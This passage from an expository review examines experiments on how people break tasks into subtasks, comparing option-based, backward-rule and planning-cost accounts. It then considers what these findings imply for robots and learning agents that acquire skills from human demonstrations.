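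The help and harm probably did not come from students learning fixed sequences of key presses, the human equivalent of macro-actions. Either second shape could follow each first shape, so a fixed sequence would have been right only half the time. Students did get faster at pressing keys that had often followed one another, but only late in a block, whereas the help and harm appeared at the start.

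These comparisons are somewhat informal, because the researchers chose the models' settings to make the simulations resemble the students and did not fit the settings to each student's choices. The option model does not specify which option a student had in mind at each press, so an exact fit would have required summing over more than 2^1000 possible histories. However, the option model had no more adjustable settings than the model with separate rules, and a second choice of settings gave the same broad patterns.

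The other experiments gave less clear results. In one, the circle and the square led to different second shapes, so participants didn't need to remember the first step. The mistakes that suggest people are using options were no longer significantly more common than other mistakes, which would fit the idea that people form options mainly when they need them. But a direct comparison with the first experiment found no significant difference, so participants may still have formed options.

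In another experiment, one dish had a familiar first step followed by a second step from a different dish. The 19 students in the laboratory did worse on this dish than on an unchanged one (p = 0.017), as the option model predicts. When their first press at the second step was wrong, they found the right key on the next press more often than with completely new rules (p = 0.012), so having learned the second step earlier still helped. The 61 online participants did as well on the recombined dish as on the unchanged one.

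Changing one part of a task can also worsen performance on another part. For the group of 26 students, only the second step had changed, but they also got worse at the first, mostly by pressing keys from the other meal. The option model did not predict this. The students may have blamed their failures on their choice of dish when only the second half of the recipe was wrong. An observer who looked only at the first step could have concluded that its rules had changed.

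### Forward and backward rules

The pattern of help and harm ruled out the simpler models but did not establish that options were the right structure. *An algorithmic account for how humans efficiently learn, transfer, and compose hierarchically* (Li and Collins, 2025) tested an alternative with 1,026 students. Each student opened a gold or silver chest and then a red or blue chest inside it. Each chest needed one of four keys, and the key for the inner chest depended on the colours of both chests.

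A student can organise the same rules in two ways. In one set that everyone practised, a red chest took key 5 after gold and key 7 after silver, and a blue chest took key 6 after gold and key 8 after silver.

- *Forward:* the gold chest activates the rule "red takes key 5, blue takes key 6". This is an option in the usual sense, because the first step commits the student to a plan for the second.
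- *Backward:* the red chest activates the rule "key 5 if the last chest was gold, key 7 if it was silver". The student makes no plan in advance and thinks back on seeing the second chest.

Both produce the same key presses once the student knows the rules, so nobody could tell them apart from recordings of a skilled player. Li and Collins therefore designed new test blocks. One kept half of the sequences from outer to inner key but broke up the pairs of keys that belonged to each inner colour. Another changed every sequence but kept those pairs, so a student with backward rules could reuse old rules.

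Among the 591 best performers, blocks that kept the pairs caused fewer extra errors than blocks that kept half the sequences (p = 0.037), as backward rules predict. Errors did not differ detectably between blocks that kept half the sequences and blocks that kept neither. The evidence from errors alone is weak, because the difference between pairs-kept and sequences-kept blocks was significant in only one of the two groups when the researchers analysed them separately. But they also fitted both models to each student's choices, and the backward model did better in every condition that included pairs-kept blocks. The two models were equally complex, so flexibility doesn't explain the backward model's advantage.

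People's multi-step units may therefore not be options, at least in this game. This matters for comparisons with learned skills, because a program that cuts recordings into options assumes that the demonstrator committed to something at the start of each piece. The students all came from one university, and the game involved no route planning, which might encourage forward rules.

Li and Collins also found that the structure people use changes as they learn. Early mistakes often came from ignoring the outer chest and using one rule for each inner colour. The full structure emerged gradually, over as many as 100 trials. If a demonstrator is still learning, recordings from the first hour and the tenth hour may reflect different subtasks.

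### Whether people choose efficient subtasks

All these experiments test how people divide tasks into subtasks. Whether those subtasks are efficient is a separate question, and the answer determines how strongly transfer should depend on whether learned skills match them. If people divide tasks in the way that most helps with new ones, skills that match their subtasks should transfer especially well.

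Solway and colleagues defined the best division as the one that makes the solutions to a whole set of tasks easiest to find. They imagine an agent whose choices are filled in at random and calculate

score of a division = combinations of choices that solve every task / all possible combinations

Suppose four errands share a stretch of five steps, with three possible moves at each step. Without subtasks, an agent choosing at random has a 1 in 3²⁰ chance of getting all 20 moves right, or about one in 3.5 billion. If the stretch is a subtask, the agent has to get its five moves right only once, and then choose the subtask at the start of each errand from four options (the three moves and the subtask). The chance is now 1 in (3⁵ × 4⁴), or about one in 62,000. The division with the highest score also gives the shortest description of the solutions, as in the compression argument.

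In maps made of two well-connected regions with a narrow link between them, the best subgoals lie at the link. Solway and colleagues tested whether people find them in four experiments:

- Forty participants learned a town of ten locations, one set of neighbours at a time, and chose where to put a bus stop before making deliveries. Every location had three neighbours. Adjusted for chance, they chose the two locations at the link 4.4 times as often as the others.
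- Ten participants made deliveries in another town. When they had to name the locations along a route in any order, they tended to name the link first.
- Twenty-one participants judged whether a location lay on the shortest route between two others. They answered correctly faster when the location was at the link.
- Thirty-five participants solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. For some problems, two solutions were equally short, but one crossed fewer boundaries between regions. Seventeen participants usually chose that solution, and seven usually chose the other.

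The first three results suggest that people notice useful subgoals without seeing a map, and the fourth extends this beyond navigation. These results don't show that people use this particular definition of efficiency, because almost any sensible theory would predict a subgoal at the only link between two regions.

### Usefulness against planning cost

Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, proposed that people choose subgoals to save themselves planning. Their measure is

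value of a set of subgoals = −average of (steps in the route + time spent planning it)

where the average covers all the journeys a person might make, using the best sequence of subgoals for each. A café on the way to the post office is a good subgoal if it makes the route much easier to work out and adds only a short detour. It can be worth using even if the person makes the trip once and never reuses any part of it.

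The best subgoals depend on how the person plans. One method the researchers considered is iterative deepening, which searches all routes up to a certain length, then starts again with a higher limit. If each step offers three choices, a goal eight steps away involves about 3⁸, or 6,561, routes of full length. Searching to the halfway point and then from there to the goal involves about 2 × 3⁴, or 162. But in a simulation on a small grid, having to go through the halfway point made a random walk slower, because the walk can often reach the goal without passing through it.

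To separate this account from its rivals, the researchers needed maps without an obvious link. They drew 30 at random from a large set of maps with eight locations. Of the 952 people who completed the experiment, they kept the 806 who had learned to navigate efficiently. These participants made 30 longer journeys, mixed with short ones, and then answered 21 questions about their subgoals. Ten asked for a place they would visit along a given route, ten asked what they would set as a subgoal, and one asked where they would like to be able to teleport.

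The table shows how much better each account predicted the answers than random choice did. The figures are likelihood-ratio statistics, and higher is better within a column.

| Account | Place along the route | Subgoal | Teleport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning cost, iterative deepening | 3,941 | 5,183 | 156 |
| Planning cost, random walk | 1,822 | 687 | 40 |
| Solway and colleagues' best division | 3,073 | 3,930 | 114 |
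| Number of earlier visits | 2,673 | 3,223 | 103 |
| Betweenness | 4,666 | 5,598 | 307 |

Planning cost with iterative deepening predicted people's subgoals better than every other account based on the purpose of subtasks, including one from *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020), in which people infer clusters in the map. The best predictor overall was betweenness, a measure of how often a location lies on the shortest paths between other locations. Betweenness usually picks out similar subgoals to iterative deepening, so Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a heuristic.

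People's subgoals therefore seem to be roughly efficient, but the evidence is mainly what people said their subgoals were. For journeys with several equally short routes, the researchers could compare the stated subgoal with the route the same person had taken earlier. The route fitted the subgoal 75.4% of the time, against 70.5% expected by chance. The difference is reliable but small, perhaps because people answered the questions minutes after the journeys, when they knew the map better. The instructions also mentioned that subgoals might help.

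The comparison may be a little unfair to Solway and colleagues. Their account divides a map into regions, which Correa and colleagues had to translate into individual subgoals, and there is no agreed way to do this. If their result holds, though, it weakens the case for expecting intended subtasks to transfer. A theory based on reuse implies that people's subtasks will recur in other tasks, while a theory based on planning effort implies only that the subtasks make planning easier.

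### What carries over to machines

A machine may not have the limits on memory and search that make a person's subtasks efficient. Someone crossing an unfamiliar town has to remember a route, and a halfway subgoal keeps the search short. A program that stores the whole map can find the shortest route between any two of eight locations almost instantly, so the subgoal saves it very little computation. An agent that begins by exploring at random resembles the random walker, which the halfway point hindered. This may partly explain why Jong and colleagues' agent learned more slowly when it could head for doorways from the start.

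Conversely, a robot may need a subtask that no person would bother with, such as the stop just above the stapler in the earlier example. The efficiency of human subtasks is therefore a reason to expect some transfer to a machine with similar limits and tasks, but it does not guarantee that skills matching those subtasks will transfer better than other skills.

The testing method carries over to machines better than the efficiency measure does. A researcher could give a machine new tasks that keep some of the demonstrator's subtasks intact and break others, then record where it improves, where it gets worse and which mistakes it makes. The machine would have to start each new task with its old high-level policy. Most transfer tests train a new one, which has no bias towards running skills in the old order, so they can't reveal the kind of harm seen in the students. Even with the old policy,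 it can be hard to tell what a single skill is directed at, so the moved-object test would still be needed to check that the skill's goal matches the demonstrator's.

A researcher could give a human demonstrator the same new tasks as the learner. Suppose a cook always roasts potatoes after cutting them, and a robot learns from recordings of the cook. Both then get a recipe in which the cut potatoes have to be fried. If both start to roast them, that is some evidence that they divide the task in the same way. If the cook pauses after cutting but the robot goes straight to the oven, the robot has probably joined two steps that the cook keeps separate, even if its learned skills helped it learn the new recipe faster.
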